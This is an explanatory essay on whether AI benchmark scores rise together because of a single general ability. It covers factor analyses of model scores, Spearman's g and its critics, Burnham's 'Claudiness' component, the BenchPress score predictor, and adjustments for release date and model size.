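# Do AI Capabilities Rise Together Because of a Few General Principles, and What Would That Mean for Forecasts?

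## What does it mean for AI capabilities to rise together?

Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) compare their models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, such as a few hundred science questions with known answers or a collection of programming jobs that a computer can check. Benchmarks differ widely in subject, yet a model that does well on one tends to do well on the rest, and a new model usually improves on many at once. One possible reason is that all the tests draw on a single underlying ability, which may follow from a few general principles of machine learning. Another is that developers are working on many separate skills at the same time.

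OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, its September 2026 announcement of that model, contains a typical example. On FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems, Astra scored 97.6%, against 83.0% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Scores rose from 37.3% to 57.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests programming and related work at a command line, and from 22.4% to 64.6% on Terminal-Bench Science. Astra scored higher on every capability test for which OpenAI published figures for both models. But the gains were very uneven (the score on LifeSciBench, a life-science test, rose only 0.4 points), and OpenAI chose which tests to report.

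The pattern also has exceptions. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on 206 professional tasks from eleven fields, including chip design, law and biology. A later version of Astra, GPT-6.2, came first overall but was bad at software engineering. So capabilities have a strong tendency to rise together, which can have more than one explanation.

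People who discuss the tendency of AI capabilities to rise together often treat three different claims as one. The first is that models that score above average on one test usually score above average on others. The second is that a single ability causes this correlation. The third and most ambitious is that a few principles of learning produce that ability, so anyone who applies them at larger scale will get more of it.

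Scores in different subjects can correlate without any shared ability. A developer could have separate mathematics, coding and science teams that never exchange ideas or data. If all three budgets grow every year, each year's model will beat the last one in all three subjects, and the scores will correlate strongly across models.

A shared ability can also exist without a general principle behind it. Suppose models fail most tests because they lose track of long instructions. Fixing this would raise scores on all those tests, so the results do depend on one ability. But the fix might be an expensive, hand-made set of training examples that works once and leads to no further gains. Someone who had correctly identified the shared ability would still not know whether it would keep improving.

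### From a table of scores to a general factor

The statistics start from a score matrix, a table of scores with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. Most such tables have large gaps, because developers stop running old benchmarks and rarely run new ones on old models. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) uses a table of 39 models and 14 benchmarks, with 42% of the cells filled.

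We can compute a correlation between any two columns, a number between −1 and 1 that is positive when models with high scores on one benchmark tend to have high scores on the other. If every pair of benchmarks has a positive correlation, the set has a positive manifold. Krakauer computes each correlation only from models that have both scores, and requires at least five such models.

A principal component condenses the table into one score per model. The analyst first rescales every column to have mean 0 and variance 1, so that a benchmark with widely spread scores does not dominate. The first principal component is a weighted sum of each model's rescaled scores, with the weights chosen to make the sum vary most across models, provided their squares add up to 1. The second is the weighted sum, uncorrelated with the first, that captures the most remaining variation, and so on until there are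 as many components as benchmarks.

When one dimension accounts for most of the shared variation, statisticians call it a general factor. Krakauer, like many others, estimates it with the first principal component. Factor analysis is a similar method, but it excludes the variation specific to each test.

How large the first component will be is easy to work out in a simple case. Take K tests, every pair of which correlates at the same positive value r. By symmetry the best weights are equal, and since their squares must add up to 1, each is 1/√K. The variance of the weighted sum is then 1/K times the sum of all the entries in the table of correlations. That table has K ones on its diagonal and K(K − 1) entries equal to r elsewhere, so the variance comes to 1 + (K − 1)r. The K rescaled tests have a total variance of K. The first component therefore explains this share:

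(1 + (K − 1)r) / K

Three tests that correlate at 0.7 give (1 + 1.4)/3, or 80%. The other two components get 10% each. The share depends on the number of tests as well as on the correlation:

| Correlation between every pair | 3 tests | 5 tests | 10 tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 20% | 10% |
| 0.3 | 53% | 44% | 37% |
| 0.7 | 80% | 76% | 73% |
| 0.9 | 93% | 92% | 91% |

When a few tests are used to compare AI models, one component can account for most of the variance even if the tests are only weakly correlated. In the table, a correlation of 0.3 among three tests is enough to put that component's share above one half. If the correlations stay the same, the share falls towards r as the number of tests, K, grows.

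Researchers also describe a score matrix by its rank, the number of hidden dimensions needed to reproduce its entries. Suppose three models have strengths 1, 2 and 3, and three benchmarks have multipliers 10, 20 and 30. If every score is strength times multiplier, the rows are 10, 20, 30; 20, 40, 60; and 30, 60, 90. This matrix has rank one because, once the multipliers are known, one number per model is enough to rebuild it. Real scores contain noise and never fit exactly, so a matrix is called "approximately rank two" when two numbers per model nearly suffice. In *From Benchmarks to Skills*, Maimon, Cohen and colleagues ask whether benchmark results reflect many independent abilities or a small number of shared dimensions.

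### Spearman's general factor

Psychologists asked this question about people more than a century earlier. Spearman (1904), in *"General Intelligence," Objectively Determined and Measured*, compared pupils at an English preparatory school on their standing in Classics, French, English and mathematics, their musical ability, and how finely they could distinguish pitches. All fifteen correlations among these six measures were positive, ranging from 0.40, between music and pitch discrimination, to 0.83, between Classics and French.

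The fifteen correlations average about 0.61. With six tests, the formula above gives a share of 68%. The real first component's share is at least that large, because it uses the weights that maximize its share, while the formula uses equal weights.

Spearman was impressed by a pattern in the table of correlations, though he did not use principal components. In every column, the other subjects fell into nearly the same order, with Classics at the top and music or pitch at the bottom. A single common factor would produce such an order. If two tests have nothing in common except that factor, the correlation between them equals the product of their correlations with it. If one test correlates with the factor at 0.9 and another at 0.8, they will correlate with each other at 0.72. A test that correlates weakly with the factor will therefore correlate weakly with every other test.

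Spearman concluded from this that dissimilar branches of intellectual activity all draw on some "common fundamental Function (or group of Functions)". The phrase leaves open whether there is one function or several, and he expressly left the question of what it was out of the paper. But elsewhere, according to Science News' *Essence of g*, he regarded the general factor, which psychologists write as g, as more than a statistic and connected it with "mental energy".

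Spearman's theory predicted that dissimilar tests would show no correlation once the effect of the common factor was subtracted. In his own data, almost none remained. The statistician Cosma Shalizi (2007) recounts in *g, a Statistical Myth* that larger and more varied sets of tests later contradicted the prediction, and that psychologists responded by keeping g as the largest of several factors and attributing the leftover correlations to smaller ones. Most present-day uses of the term, for people or for AI models, have this weaker meaning.

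### A summary or a cause

People who do well on one cognitive test tend to do well on others. This pattern, called the positive manifold, has been found repeatedly, and almost nobody disputes it. Researchers have long disagreed, however, about what g, the general factor derived from these correlations, actually is. Krakauer distinguishes psychometric g, the first principal component of a set of test scores, from psychological g, a single mental capacity that makes the scores correlate. A researcher can compute psychometric g from the scores and still reject psychological g, which is a hypothesis about how minds work.

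A factor can summarise correlated attributes without causing them, as Shalizi's analysis of cars shows. He analysed ten attributes of different car models and found that two factors described 83% of the variation. The leading factor rose with price, engine size, length, weight, horsepower and nearly everything else except fuel economy. It amounts to "bigness" and describes the car market well, but it isn't what makes a car long or powerful. If a manufacturer fits longer bumpers, the car's length and its score on the factor both rise, but its engine doesn't become more powerful.

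The same reasoning gives a test for any general factor. If the factor causes the scores, whatever raises it will raise all the scores that depend on it, whereas if it only summarizes them, work on one score will move the summary a little and leave the other scores unchanged. Telling the two apart therefore takes an intervention, or at least evidence about what happens when someone changes one thing and leaves the rest alone.

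The size of the factor is a poor substitute for such evidence. Shalizi points out that algebra alone guarantees that any set of positively correlated variables has a leading factor to which every variable contributes positively. He generated a thousand random tables of positive correlations among five imaginary tests, with no causal structure behind them, and the leading factor described 47% of the variance on average. For real intelligence tests, he puts the usual figure between a quarter and two thirds.

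This argument removes a reason to believe in a single cause but, as Shalizi grants, it doesn't show that there isn't one. His other doubts about g come from neuroscience and cognitive psychology, which have no direct bearing on AI models.

For those models, Krakauer considers the factor closer to a cause if the correlation comes from a common mechanism, such as the design of the neural network or the objective on which developers train it. The factor is closer to a summary if the correlation comes from overlapping training text, or merely from later models being better than earlier ones. Overlapping text is hard to classify because it may well be a real common cause of the scores, but it lies outside the model and is not an ability.

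### The deep world and the contingent world

In *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, published by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, Greg Burnham frames the question in terms that suit AI better than those of intelligence testing. He describes two worlds that could produce the same scores.

In the deep world, one underlying ability determines how well models do on tasks that look unrelated. This ability is the only thing developers can improve, and improving it makes a model better at everything. In the contingent world, models can have many separate abilities, and improving each one takes completely unrelated work. The abilities still rise together because customers want models that can do many things, so developers work on all of them.

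The history of AI has looked like each of these at different times. AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the best human players of the board game go in 2016, was superhuman at go and could do nothing else. In the contingent world, progress looks like this, with a separate project for every skill. Early large language models looked more like the other case. Their developers trained them only to predict the next piece of text on loosely filtered web pages, and the models overtook specialised systems on one language task after another.

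Neither example settles the matter. AlphaGo trained only on go, so its narrowness is little evidence of what broader training would have produced. The language models trained on broad data, but web text contains translations, summaries, and questions with their answers. A model could have learned many separate skills from that text, and this would have looked from outside like a single ability growing.

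We can't distinguish the deep world from the contingent one by benchmark scores either. Suppose that three successive models score 40, 55 and 70 in mathematics and 35, 52 and 68 in coding. In the deep world, the developer has twice found a way to improve general ability. In the contingent world, a mathematics team and a coding team have each made two separate advances. Both worlds produce the same score matrix, so every correlation, component and rank computed from it is also the same. But if the developer had disbanded the coding team after the first model, coding would have kept improving in the deep world and stopped improving in the contingent one.

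Burnham says that scores look the same in both worlds "to a first approximation", though he takes a small second component in his own analysis as slight evidence for the contingent world. He gives more weight to developers' heavy spending on specialised training data, which would make little sense if general ability were all that counted. He notes that this evidence is also ambiguous, because training on specialised tasks might improve performance on others. *Nobody is doing AI benchmarking right* makes a similar concession from the opposite side. It says that language models are certainly gaining more than a collection of trained-in skills, but grants that rising scores on narrow benchmarks are not enough to show it.

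The two worlds are extremes, and the truth may differ from one pair of tasks to the next. Mathematics and physics problems could share a lot, while mathematics and reading images could share very little. A general training method is compatible with both worlds, since developers can apply one method to a hundred separate datasets and get a hundred separate skills.

In the deep world, a forecaster can follow one measure of general ability and expect that ability to carry over to tasks nobody has tested or trained for. In the contingent world, the forecaster has to know which skills developers are paying to improve and how long they can keep paying, because a skill that gets no investment may not improve.

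## How closely do scores on different benchmarks track one another?

Scores on different benchmarks correlate strongly, whichever of Burnham's two worlds is real. Several groups have measured this correlation since 2023, but they disagree about whether it takes one, two, three or more dimensions to describe the differences between models.

### Early factor analyses

In *Revealing the Structure of Language Model Capabilities*, Burnell and colleagues (2023) analysed the scores of 29 language models on 27 tasks from HELM, a large public collection of tests. They found three factors, which they named reasoning, comprehension and core language modelling.

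*Evidence of Interrelated Cognitive-like Capabilities in Large Language Models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2024) used a much larger sample of 591 models with scores on 12 tests. It found positive correlations among all the tests and a strong general factor. Later papers differ on how much of the variance this factor explains, with some giving 66% and others 85%. The 66% appears to come from the 591-model analysis. The 85% comes from a 2023 preprint by Ilić alone, which covered 1,232 models from one public leaderboard and 88 from another, and which the 591-model analysis replaced. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (Zeng and Papailiopoulos, 2026) is among the papers that attribute the 85% to the 591 models.

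### Correlations between pairs of benchmarks

The simplest way to measure the overlap is to compare benchmarks two at a time. Epoch AI did this with rank correlations, which compare only the order in which two benchmarks place the models. A value of 1 means the same order and −1 means the reverse order. Rank correlations suit benchmarks because scores bunch together as models approach the top of a scale, which distorts the relationship between two sets of scores but doesn't change the order of the models.

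Epoch kept only benchmarks that shared at least five models with every other benchmark, and sorted them by hand into mathematics, coding, reasoning and "other". The median correlation across all pairs of benchmarks was 0.73. It was only a little higher for pairs from the same category (0.79) than for pairs from different categories (0.68).

One passage in Epoch AI's write-up swaps the medians for same and different categories by mistake, and the number of benchmarks is 17 in the introduction but 15 in the description of the analysis. The shorter newsletter version again gives medians of 0.68 across categories and 0.79 within them, with 15 benchmarks.

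Correlations from as few as five models are fragile. If two benchmarks rank five models in the same order, except that the best model on one comes last on the other, the rank correlation is 0 instead of 1. A median over about a hundred pairs of benchmarks is steadier than the correlation for any one pair, though the pairs share many of the same models. Epoch also warns that benchmarks whose models were released over many years will show higher correlations, since models released years apart rank the same way on almost any test.

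### One factor across 156 models

In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026) had enough models for a full factor analysis. They used scores for 156 models on ten benchmarks from Artificial Analysis, a company that evaluates AI models. The benchmarks cover science questions, programming, competition mathematics, long documents, following instructions and using software tools. A single factor accounted for 75% of the variance in scores.

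Each benchmark has a loading, which is its correlation with the factor. Loadings ranged from 0.77 for Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions from many academic fields, to 0.94 for GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Squaring a loading gives the share of variance that the benchmark has in common with the factor, which is 59% for Humanity's Last Exam and 89% for GPQA Diamond. The average share across the ten benchmarks is the 75% above. If the factor were the only source of correlation between GPQA Diamond and the programming benchmark LiveCodeBench, their scores would correlate at 0.87 by Spearman's product rule.

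Haznitrama and colleagues also adapted three tests that psychologists use on people. In Raven's matrices, the model has to find the missing piece in a grid of patterns. In a test of spatial working memory, it searches boxes for hidden tokens and loses marks for reopening boxes it has already ruled out. In the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, it matches cards by a rule that changes without warning.

The researchers gave these tests, which were not part of the factor analysis, to ten models and compared each model's results with its average on eleven standard benchmarks (the ten above plus one that uses images). The overall score on the new tests correlated with that average at 0.86, so models that did well on the standard benchmarks mostly did well on the new tests too.

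The picture version of Raven's matrices was an exception, with a correlation of only 0.09. Qwen3-VL-235B, an open model built to handle images, solved an average of 49% across the puzzle types, ahead of Gemini 3 Pro at 40% and GPT-5 at 28%. Guessing would give 12.5%, and people average 81%. Scores on the same puzzles had a correlation of 0.87 with scores on ARC-AGI-2, another test of abstract visual patterns. But only six models had both scores, and only Gemini 3 Pro scored above 10% on ARC-AGI-2.

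Ten models are too few to estimate any of these correlations precisely. Still, the low correlation is a reason to be cautious about applying the 75% figure to other kinds of benchmarks. That figure describes ten benchmarks that are mostly text, and a test that depends on vision may rank the same models quite differently.

Maimon and colleagues used a broader sample of 60 models and 44 tasks. They also found that far fewer than 44 dimensions account for most of the differences in scores, but they describe a small set of underlying skills rather than the single general factor that Haznitrama and colleagues describe.

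A single factor also dominates when models work as agents, using software tools to carry out tasks with many steps. In *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index*, Shi, Lin and colleagues (2026) ran eight models on 54 benchmarks. They tested each model with two harnesses, the programs that connect a model to its tools and return the results, for a total of 16 combinations. The team ran every test itself, so it did not rely on scores that developers had chosen to publish.

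One shared factor explained most of the variation in scores, and the harnesses added one more dimension of variation. Shi and colleagues picked out 12 benchmarks, and every other benchmark had a rank correlation of at least 0.7 with one of those 12. Specialised benchmarks, such as FinanceAgent for financial analysis and LabBench for biology research, were the hardest to predict from the others. However, the eight models range from GPT-5-nano to Claude Opus 4.6. With gaps in ability that large, most benchmarks would rank the models similarly even if they tested rather different things.

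### Burnham's "Claudiness" component

In his analysis for Epoch AI, Burnham looked at what is left in the scores after removing the main component. He kept benchmarks created in 2023 or later and models with at least eight scores. Where a model had results at several reasoning settings, which control how long it works before answering, he took the highest.

The table still had gaps, and principal component analysis needs a complete table. Before filling the gaps, Burnham applied a logit transform, which replaces a score s, written as a fraction, with ln(s/(1 − s)). This stretches both ends of the scale. A rise from 50% to 60% becomes 0.4, while one from 89% to 99% becomes 2.5, which reflects how much harder the last few points usually are to gain. He then estimated each missing score from the five most similar cases in the data, giving closer ones more weight.

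Filling gaps in this way may make the table look more regular than a full set of real scores would, because estimates based on similar cases can't reveal a model that departs from the usual pattern.

The first component captured about half of the variance. Its weights were all positive and fairly even, ranging from 0.19 to 0.30 over the twelve benchmarks that made up 80% of the total weight. A model's score on this component is therefore close to an ordinary average of its benchmark scores, and Burnham calls the component general capability.

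To decide which other components were real, Burnham used parallel analysis, the method Haznitrama and colleagues used to settle on one factor. A table of random numbers also has a largest component, because some columns correlate by chance. So the researcher generates random tables of the same shape and keeps only the components of the real data that are larger than their random counterparts. Burnham's first component passed this test easily, the second was borderline, and the rest were no larger than noise would produce.

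The second component had positive weights on benchmarks in which a model operates a computer or does office work, and negative weights on video, visual puzzles and the hardest FrontierMath problems. Burnham first described it as "good at agentic tasks, but bad at vision… and also bad at math?" A colleague recognised this as a description of Claude, Anthropic's model family, and Burnham named the component "Claudiness". The five models that scored highest on it were all Claude models. The five that scored lowest were all from OpenAI and included both GPT-5 and the much weaker GPT-4o-mini, so the component has little to do with how capable a model is overall.

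Burnham considers general capability plus noise a good approximation of benchmark scores, but he infers that it doesn't explain them entirely. Anthropic had concentrated on agentic coding without investing similarly in advanced mathematics, and its models were not exceptional at advanced mathematics. He thinks this suggests that improvement in one area carries over only partly to others, which would favour the contingent world.

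He also says that this is "not very strong evidence". The component is barely distinguishable from chance, and he and his colleague interpreted it only after seeing the results. Even if the second component is real, it could reflect developers' different priorities, while most of what their models can do still comes from a shared ability.

### Predicting hidden scores

If a few dimensions govern benchmark scores, it should be possible to hide some of a model's scores and predict them from the rest. Zeng and Papailiopoulos of Microsoft Research tested this using scores from developers' announcements, technical reports and public leaderboards. They dropped models with fewer than 15 scores and benchmarks with fewer than eight, which left 84 models and 133 benchmarks. Scores were available for 2,604 of the 11,172 possible model-benchmark pairs, or 23.3%.

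Zeng and Papailiopoulos first tested how many dimensions to use. Their method fills the gaps in the table with guesses, finds the closest approximation to the table that has a chosen number of dimensions, and replaces the guesses with values from that approximation. It repeats the last two steps until the values settle. When they compared the results for different numbers of dimensions with the scores they had hidden, the error was lowest with two. Using too few dimensions leaves out real differences between models, while using too many makes the method fit accidents in the visible scores that don't help predict the hidden ones.

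To check that the method wasn't simply copying from near-identical models, such as two versions of the same GPT release, Zeng and Papailiopoulos removed the 17 newest models and predicted each one separately from older models and part of its own scores. Two dimensions still worked best on logit-transformed scores, but one, two and three dimensions did about equally well on untransformed scores. The case for exactly two is therefore weaker than the main result suggests.

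They also looked at blocks of the table with no missing scores. In these, one component explained 78% to 90% of the variance, and two explained 91% to 98%. But the blocks are small. The one with the most benchmarks has 13, but only six models, and six models can differ along at most five dimensions, whatever the tests measure.

The main dimension again looks like general capability. In the completed table, all 133 benchmarks contribute to it with the same sign. Filling in the missing scores could have created some of that agreement, so Zeng and Papailiopoulos repeated the check using only published scores. 131 of the 133 benchmarks still correlated positively with the main dimension.

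The other dimension has coding and long-document tasks towards one end and competition mathematics and web research towards the other. Four of the five models at the coding end are Claude models. This resembles Burnham's component, which also had Claude models and mathematics on opposite sides. The match is only partial, because Burnham's agentic benchmarks were on Claude's side and the web-research benchmarks here are not. The two analyses are also not independent, since Zeng and Papailiopoulos took some of their scores from Epoch's collection.

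For the predictions themselves they built a program called BenchPress. It applies the logit transform to percentage scores and rescales every benchmark to mean 0 and variance 1. It then predicts each missing score as

model average + benchmark average − overall average + a₁b₁ + a₂b₂

where a₁ and a₂ are two numbers that describe the model, and b₁ and b₂ are two that describe the benchmark. To find them, the program holds the benchmark numbers fixed and solves for the model numbers, then does the reverse, and keeps alternating. A penalty on large values keeps it from reading too much into a handful of scores. Finally, it converts the result back to the original scale. Strictly speaking, BenchPress uses three numbers per model, because the model's average comes on top of a₁ and a₂.

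When Zeng and Papailiopoulos hid half of each model's scores, the median error was 4.6 points. They compared this with two simple baselines:

| Method | Median error |
|---|---|
| Predict the benchmark's average score | about 10 points |
| Predict from the model's overall strength | about 8 points |
| BenchPress | 4.6 points |

Knowing a model's overall strength reduces the error by about two points, and BenchPress reduces it by another three or four. Some of that further reduction may come from BenchPress estimating overall strength better than a plain average does, rather than from a second dimension.

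A median error of 4.6 points is small by the standards of benchmarking. Zeng and Papailiopoulos note that scores can vary by 1 to 3 points when the same test is rerun, and by more than 5 when the testing software changes. But the median doesn't show how large the worst errors are, and their best prediction intervals had to be about 27 points wide to contain the true score 90% of the time. BenchPress is better at ranking models than at predicting exact scores. When two models were at least five points apart on a benchmark, it ranked them correctly 92% of the time.

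How much BenchPress improves on predicting each benchmark's median depends on the data. On a separate table built from HELM, BenchPress had a median error of 2.9 points, against 4.1 for the baseline. On Every Eval Ever, a larger public collection, the median errors were 2.9 and 7.0 points. On an updated table from August 2026, with 129 models and 253 benchmarks, BenchPress's error was 4.4 points.

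#### Newly released models

Forecasters care more about future models than about missing scores for existing ones. Zeng and Papailiopoulos approximated the task of predicting future models' scores with 27 models released between DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025 and GPT-5.1 that November. For each one, they fitted BenchPress only to models released earlier, revealed a few of the new model's scores and predicted the others. The median error was 9.2 points with one revealed score, 4.8 with five and 2.6 with ten.

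These figures understate the method's error because they count the revealed scores as predictions with zero error. Grok 3 Beta has only 21 scores. After the researchers reveal ten of them, ten of the errors are zero, and the median is the smallest of the 11 real errors. That helps to explain its reported error of 0.5 points. The problem matters much less for models with many scores. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, which has 79, the error was 7.0 points after five revealed scores and 5.7 after ten. For GPT-5, which has 67, it was 4.7 and 4.2. Four to seven points is a fairer estimate of the error in predicting a new model's scores from a few early results.

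BenchPress can estimate a model's remaining benchmark scores only once a few are known, so it can't predict how good a model will be before anyone has tested it.

#### What BenchPress predicts badly

BenchPress's errors were about forty times as large for the hardest model to predict as for the easiest. They were larger for weaker models, models that don't reason at length before answering, and models with few published scores or no close counterpart in the table. When Zeng and Papailiopoulos predicted the newest third of the models, fitting BenchPress to the oldest third gave larger errors than fitting it to the middle third. Among the 27 new releases, the largest error after five revealed scores was 7.5 points, for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. GPT-4.1 nano, a small and cheap model, had the largest error as a percentage of its actual scores, about 16%, and revealing more scores did not reduce it.

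Scores were harder to predict on benchmarks where they varied widely, where few models had been tested, or where no other benchmark tracked them closely. To find the outliers, Zeng and Papailiopoulos paired each benchmark with the one that correlated with it most strongly, whether positively or negatively. The correlation had an absolute value of at least 0.85 for 127 of the 132 benchmarks they could test.

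A set of safety tests had the weakest correlation with its best-matching benchmark, at 0.62, followed by MRCR v1, which tests whether a model can find details in very long texts, at 0.68. HealthBench, a test of medical conversations, had a correlation of −0.79 with its best match, so models that scored higher on HealthBench tended to score lower on the other benchmark. Predicting scores on ComplexFuncBench, a test of using software tools, from its best match gave a median error of 11.4 points.

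Some of the high correlations in this exercise may be due to chance. GDPval, which covers professional work, correlates at 0.99 with WideSearch, which covers web research, but only five models have scores on both. When a researcher picks the best match from more than a hundred candidates, and some pairs of benchmarks have only five models in common, a few near-perfect correlations will appear by luck.

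In a stronger test, Zeng and Papailiopoulos deleted, for each of 43 benchmarks, every other benchmark in the same category. BenchPress then had to predict a mathematics score, for example, without any other mathematics scores. They detected no increase in error. This agrees with Epoch's finding that correlations are nearly as high across subjects as within them, and it is evidence against the idea that benchmarks are predictable only because many of them test the same subject.

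### Why studies find different numbers of factors

The main analyses differ in almost every respect that could affect the count:

| Analysis | Models | Tests | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 | Three factors |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | A strong general factor |
| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 | 10 | One factor |
| Maimon and colleagues | 60 | 44 | A small set of skills |
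| Burnham | At least 8 scores each | From 2023 or later | One component, and a borderline second |
| Zeng and Papailiopoulos | 84 | 133 | Two dimensions |
| Shi and colleagues | 8, each with 2 harnesses | 54 | One factor, and another from the harnesses |

Some of the disagreement is only about how many components to count. Epoch AI's median correlation is 0.79 between tests in the same subject and 0.68 between tests in different subjects. If nine tests, three each in mathematics, coding and reasoning, correlated at exactly these values, the first principal component would explain 74% of the variance, the next two 6% each, and the other six about 2% each.

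A common rule is to keep only components that explain more than one test's share of the variance, which is 11% here. That rule leaves one factor. Accounting for 85% of the variance takes three components, which together reach 86%. Both results are compatible with describing the same scores by three correlated subject factors, much as psychologists place several narrower abilities under g.

The choice of models can change the number of factors even if the abilities behind the scores stay the same. Suppose the analyst drops the weakest and strongest models, so that the variation in general ability falls to a tenth, while random noise and the differences between subjects stay the same. The correlations then fall to 0.46 within a subject and 0.18 between subjects. The first component now explains only 33% of the variance and the next two about 15% each, so the rule that gave one factor now gives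 three. Most of the published analyses mix very weak models with very strong ones, which makes a large general factor more likely. The table that Zeng and Papailiopoulos used, for example, runs from Llama 3.2 1B, a model small enough for a phone, to GPT-5.5.

Researchers also differ in how they decide which dimensions to keep. Parallel analysis keeps a component only if it is larger than chance would produce. Zeng and Papailiopoulos kept a dimension if it improved their predictions of hidden scores, and a small but consistent difference between models can do that. A second dimension can therefore be borderline in Burnham's analysis and still be useful in theirs.

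Factor analysis sets aside whatever is specific to a single test, so a factor can appear only if several tests share it. If Haznitrama and colleagues had included their picture puzzles in the analysis of 156 models, the puzzles would probably have shown up as one benchmark with a low loading. With half a dozen tests of the same kind, they might have found a second factor for visual reasoning. They analysed ten benchmarks that developers and evaluators already run on more than a hundred models. A skill that hardly anyone tests can't appear as a factor in such a table, however much models differ in it.

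## Could the scores correlate without any shared ability?

Benchmark scores could correlate strongly even if AI models had no shared ability across subjects. Newer models might be better at everything, or the tests might draw on overlapping sets of small skills. The choice of training data, targets, models and tests can also raise correlations. Researchers can check predictions from most of these explanations.

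### Release date

Suppose developers improve mathematics and law separately but at the same steady pace. A model's score in each subject is then the sum of a trend that depends on its release date and a part unrelated to the other subject. Suppose also that, across models from many years, the trend has a variance of 4 and the unrelated part has a variance of 1. Each score then has a variance of 5, of which 4 is shared, so the two scores have a correlation of 0.8. With ten such skills, the first principal component would explain 82% of the variance. But among models released on the same day, the trend is the same for all of them, so the correlation is zero.

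We can therefore test this explanation by comparing models of about the same age. Epoch AI's data on time horizons run from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025), but Fiction.liveBench, a test of reading long stories, is closer to the comparison we need because it covers only models released since December 2024.

Another method is to subtract the trend over time. Krakauer fitted a straight line to each benchmark's scores by release date and kept only each model's distance from the line. He did this for the 19 models with scores on all five benchmarks: MMLU (a broad multiple-choice exam), GSM8K (school arithmetic), MATH (competition mathematics), HumanEval (short programming tasks) and GPQA Diamond. Release date explained 47% to 72% of the variance in scores, depending on the benchmark. After he removed it, the average correlation between benchmarks fell from 0.82 to 0.71, and the first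 component's share of the variance fell from 90% to 77%. All ten pairwise correlations remained positive.

Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, made a similar adjustment for date using more and newer models. The data came from Artificial Analysis in July 2026 and covered 96 configurations (a model at one reasoning setting) with scores on all twelve benchmarks. The largest of the three factors Zhu extracted accounted for 74.5% of the variation common to the tests before the adjustment and 59.6% after it. This drop of 14.9 points is uncertain, with a 95% interval from a rise of 5.3 points to a drop of 32.7. When Zhu kept only one configuration of each model, the share fell by 24.1 points from 90.2%. Parallel analysis still supported a single factor after the adjustment.

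Release date therefore inflates the general factor but doesn't account for all of it. Subtracting the trend over time shrinks the factor, but the size of the drop is hard to interpret, because the subtraction would also remove much of any real general ability that improved every year. What remains is easier to interpret, since a steady trend over time can't have produced it.

The correlation that remains after adjusting for release date may still not come from a shared ability. Models released in the same month differ in size and cost, and a rich developer can afford better mathematics and law teams than a poor one. In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2026) adjusted for size instead of date, using 4,395 open models and 19 kinds of task. The average correlation fell from 0.64 to 0.48, and a few pairs of tasks became slightly negatively correlated.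 Size, like the computing power used in training, may be a common cause of scores in many subjects without being an ability itself.

### Krakauer's claim that the general factor has weakened

Krakauer also used release dates to ask whether the general factor has changed. His table runs from February 2019 to December 2025, but only 22 of its 39 models have scores on all of MMLU, GSM8K, MATH and HumanEval. He divided these into four periods and ran a separate analysis of each:

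| Period | Models | Average correlation | First component's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 0.72 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 0.90 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 0.73 | 80% |
| From September 2024 | 4 | 0.43 | 64% |

Krakauer argues that until early 2024 all developers followed the same recipe of larger models and more data, which improved everything together. They then began to specialise, building models that reason at length before answering, models that use tools and models tuned for code. He argues that this split the general factor.

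The fall to 64% can't support this, because it is based on only four models. Four models can differ from their average in only three independent ways, so the first component must account for at least a third of the variance. With random scores on four unrelated tests, it would account for about 60% on average. A share of 64% is therefore close to what we would expect with no general factor, but it could also occur by chance in a sample of four models if there were a strong one. Krakauer acknowledges that four models are too few for parallel analysis and calls the result descriptive.

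Where he could run parallel analysis, which uses shuffled copies of the real scores, the same problem appeared with more models. With seven models and these four benchmarks, the first component still explained 64% or more of the variance in one out of twenty shuffles.

Krakauer has better evidence from the two middle periods. With GPQA Diamond added, each has seven models with complete scores, and the first component's share falls from 92% in the earlier period to 77% in the later one. Both shares are well above what shuffling produces, so a general factor was probably present in both periods. It is less clear whether that factor weakened. Release dates could explain some of the fall, although Krakauer rules them out because models within a period are only months apart. The earlier period lasted thirteen months and the later one six, so the trend had more time to raise the correlations in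 the earlier one. The later models may also have been closer together in general ability, which would lower the share too.

When Krakauer added models one at a time in order of release instead of separating them into periods, the share hardly changed. On four benchmarks, it peaked at 95.5% in early 2024 and ended at 93.3%. A statistical test showed a significant change in early 2024, but he warns that the test wasn't designed for a sequence in which each step reuses all the models from the step before.

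After he removes the first component, seven of the ten correlations between the five benchmarks become negative, and the average of all ten is −0.24. He takes this as a further sign of specialisation, with models gaining some skills at the expense of others. But removing the component would itself produce most of this pattern. The five benchmarks have nearly equal weights in the first component, so a model's five leftover scores must add up to about zero, and a model that is above average on one benchmark has to be below average on others. If the leftover scores are equally variable, their average correlation must be −1/4, almost exactly what he found. The two strongest positive correlations, MATH with GPQA Diamond (0.59) and GSM8K with HumanEval (0.53), are more interesting because they suggest smaller groups of related skills beneath the general factor.

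### Thomson's sampling model

The correlations that remain after removing the effect of date or size need not come from one ability, even though they look as if they do. The psychologist Godfrey Thomson showed over a century ago that such correlations can arise without one. In his model, the mind has a great many small, independent elements. Each test draws on a random selection of them, and the score is their sum.

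Suppose there are 1,000 elements, each with a variance of 1, and each test uses a random 60% of them. Each test's score then has a variance of 600. Two tests share 360 elements on average, so their scores have a covariance of 360 and a correlation of 360/600, or 0.6. For ten tests, the formula for equally correlated tests gives the first component a share of (1 + 9 × 0.6)/10, or 64%, and each of the others 4%.

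This looks like a strong general factor, but the model contains no general ability. All ten tests share only about six of the 1,000 elements, and strength in one element is unrelated to strength in another.

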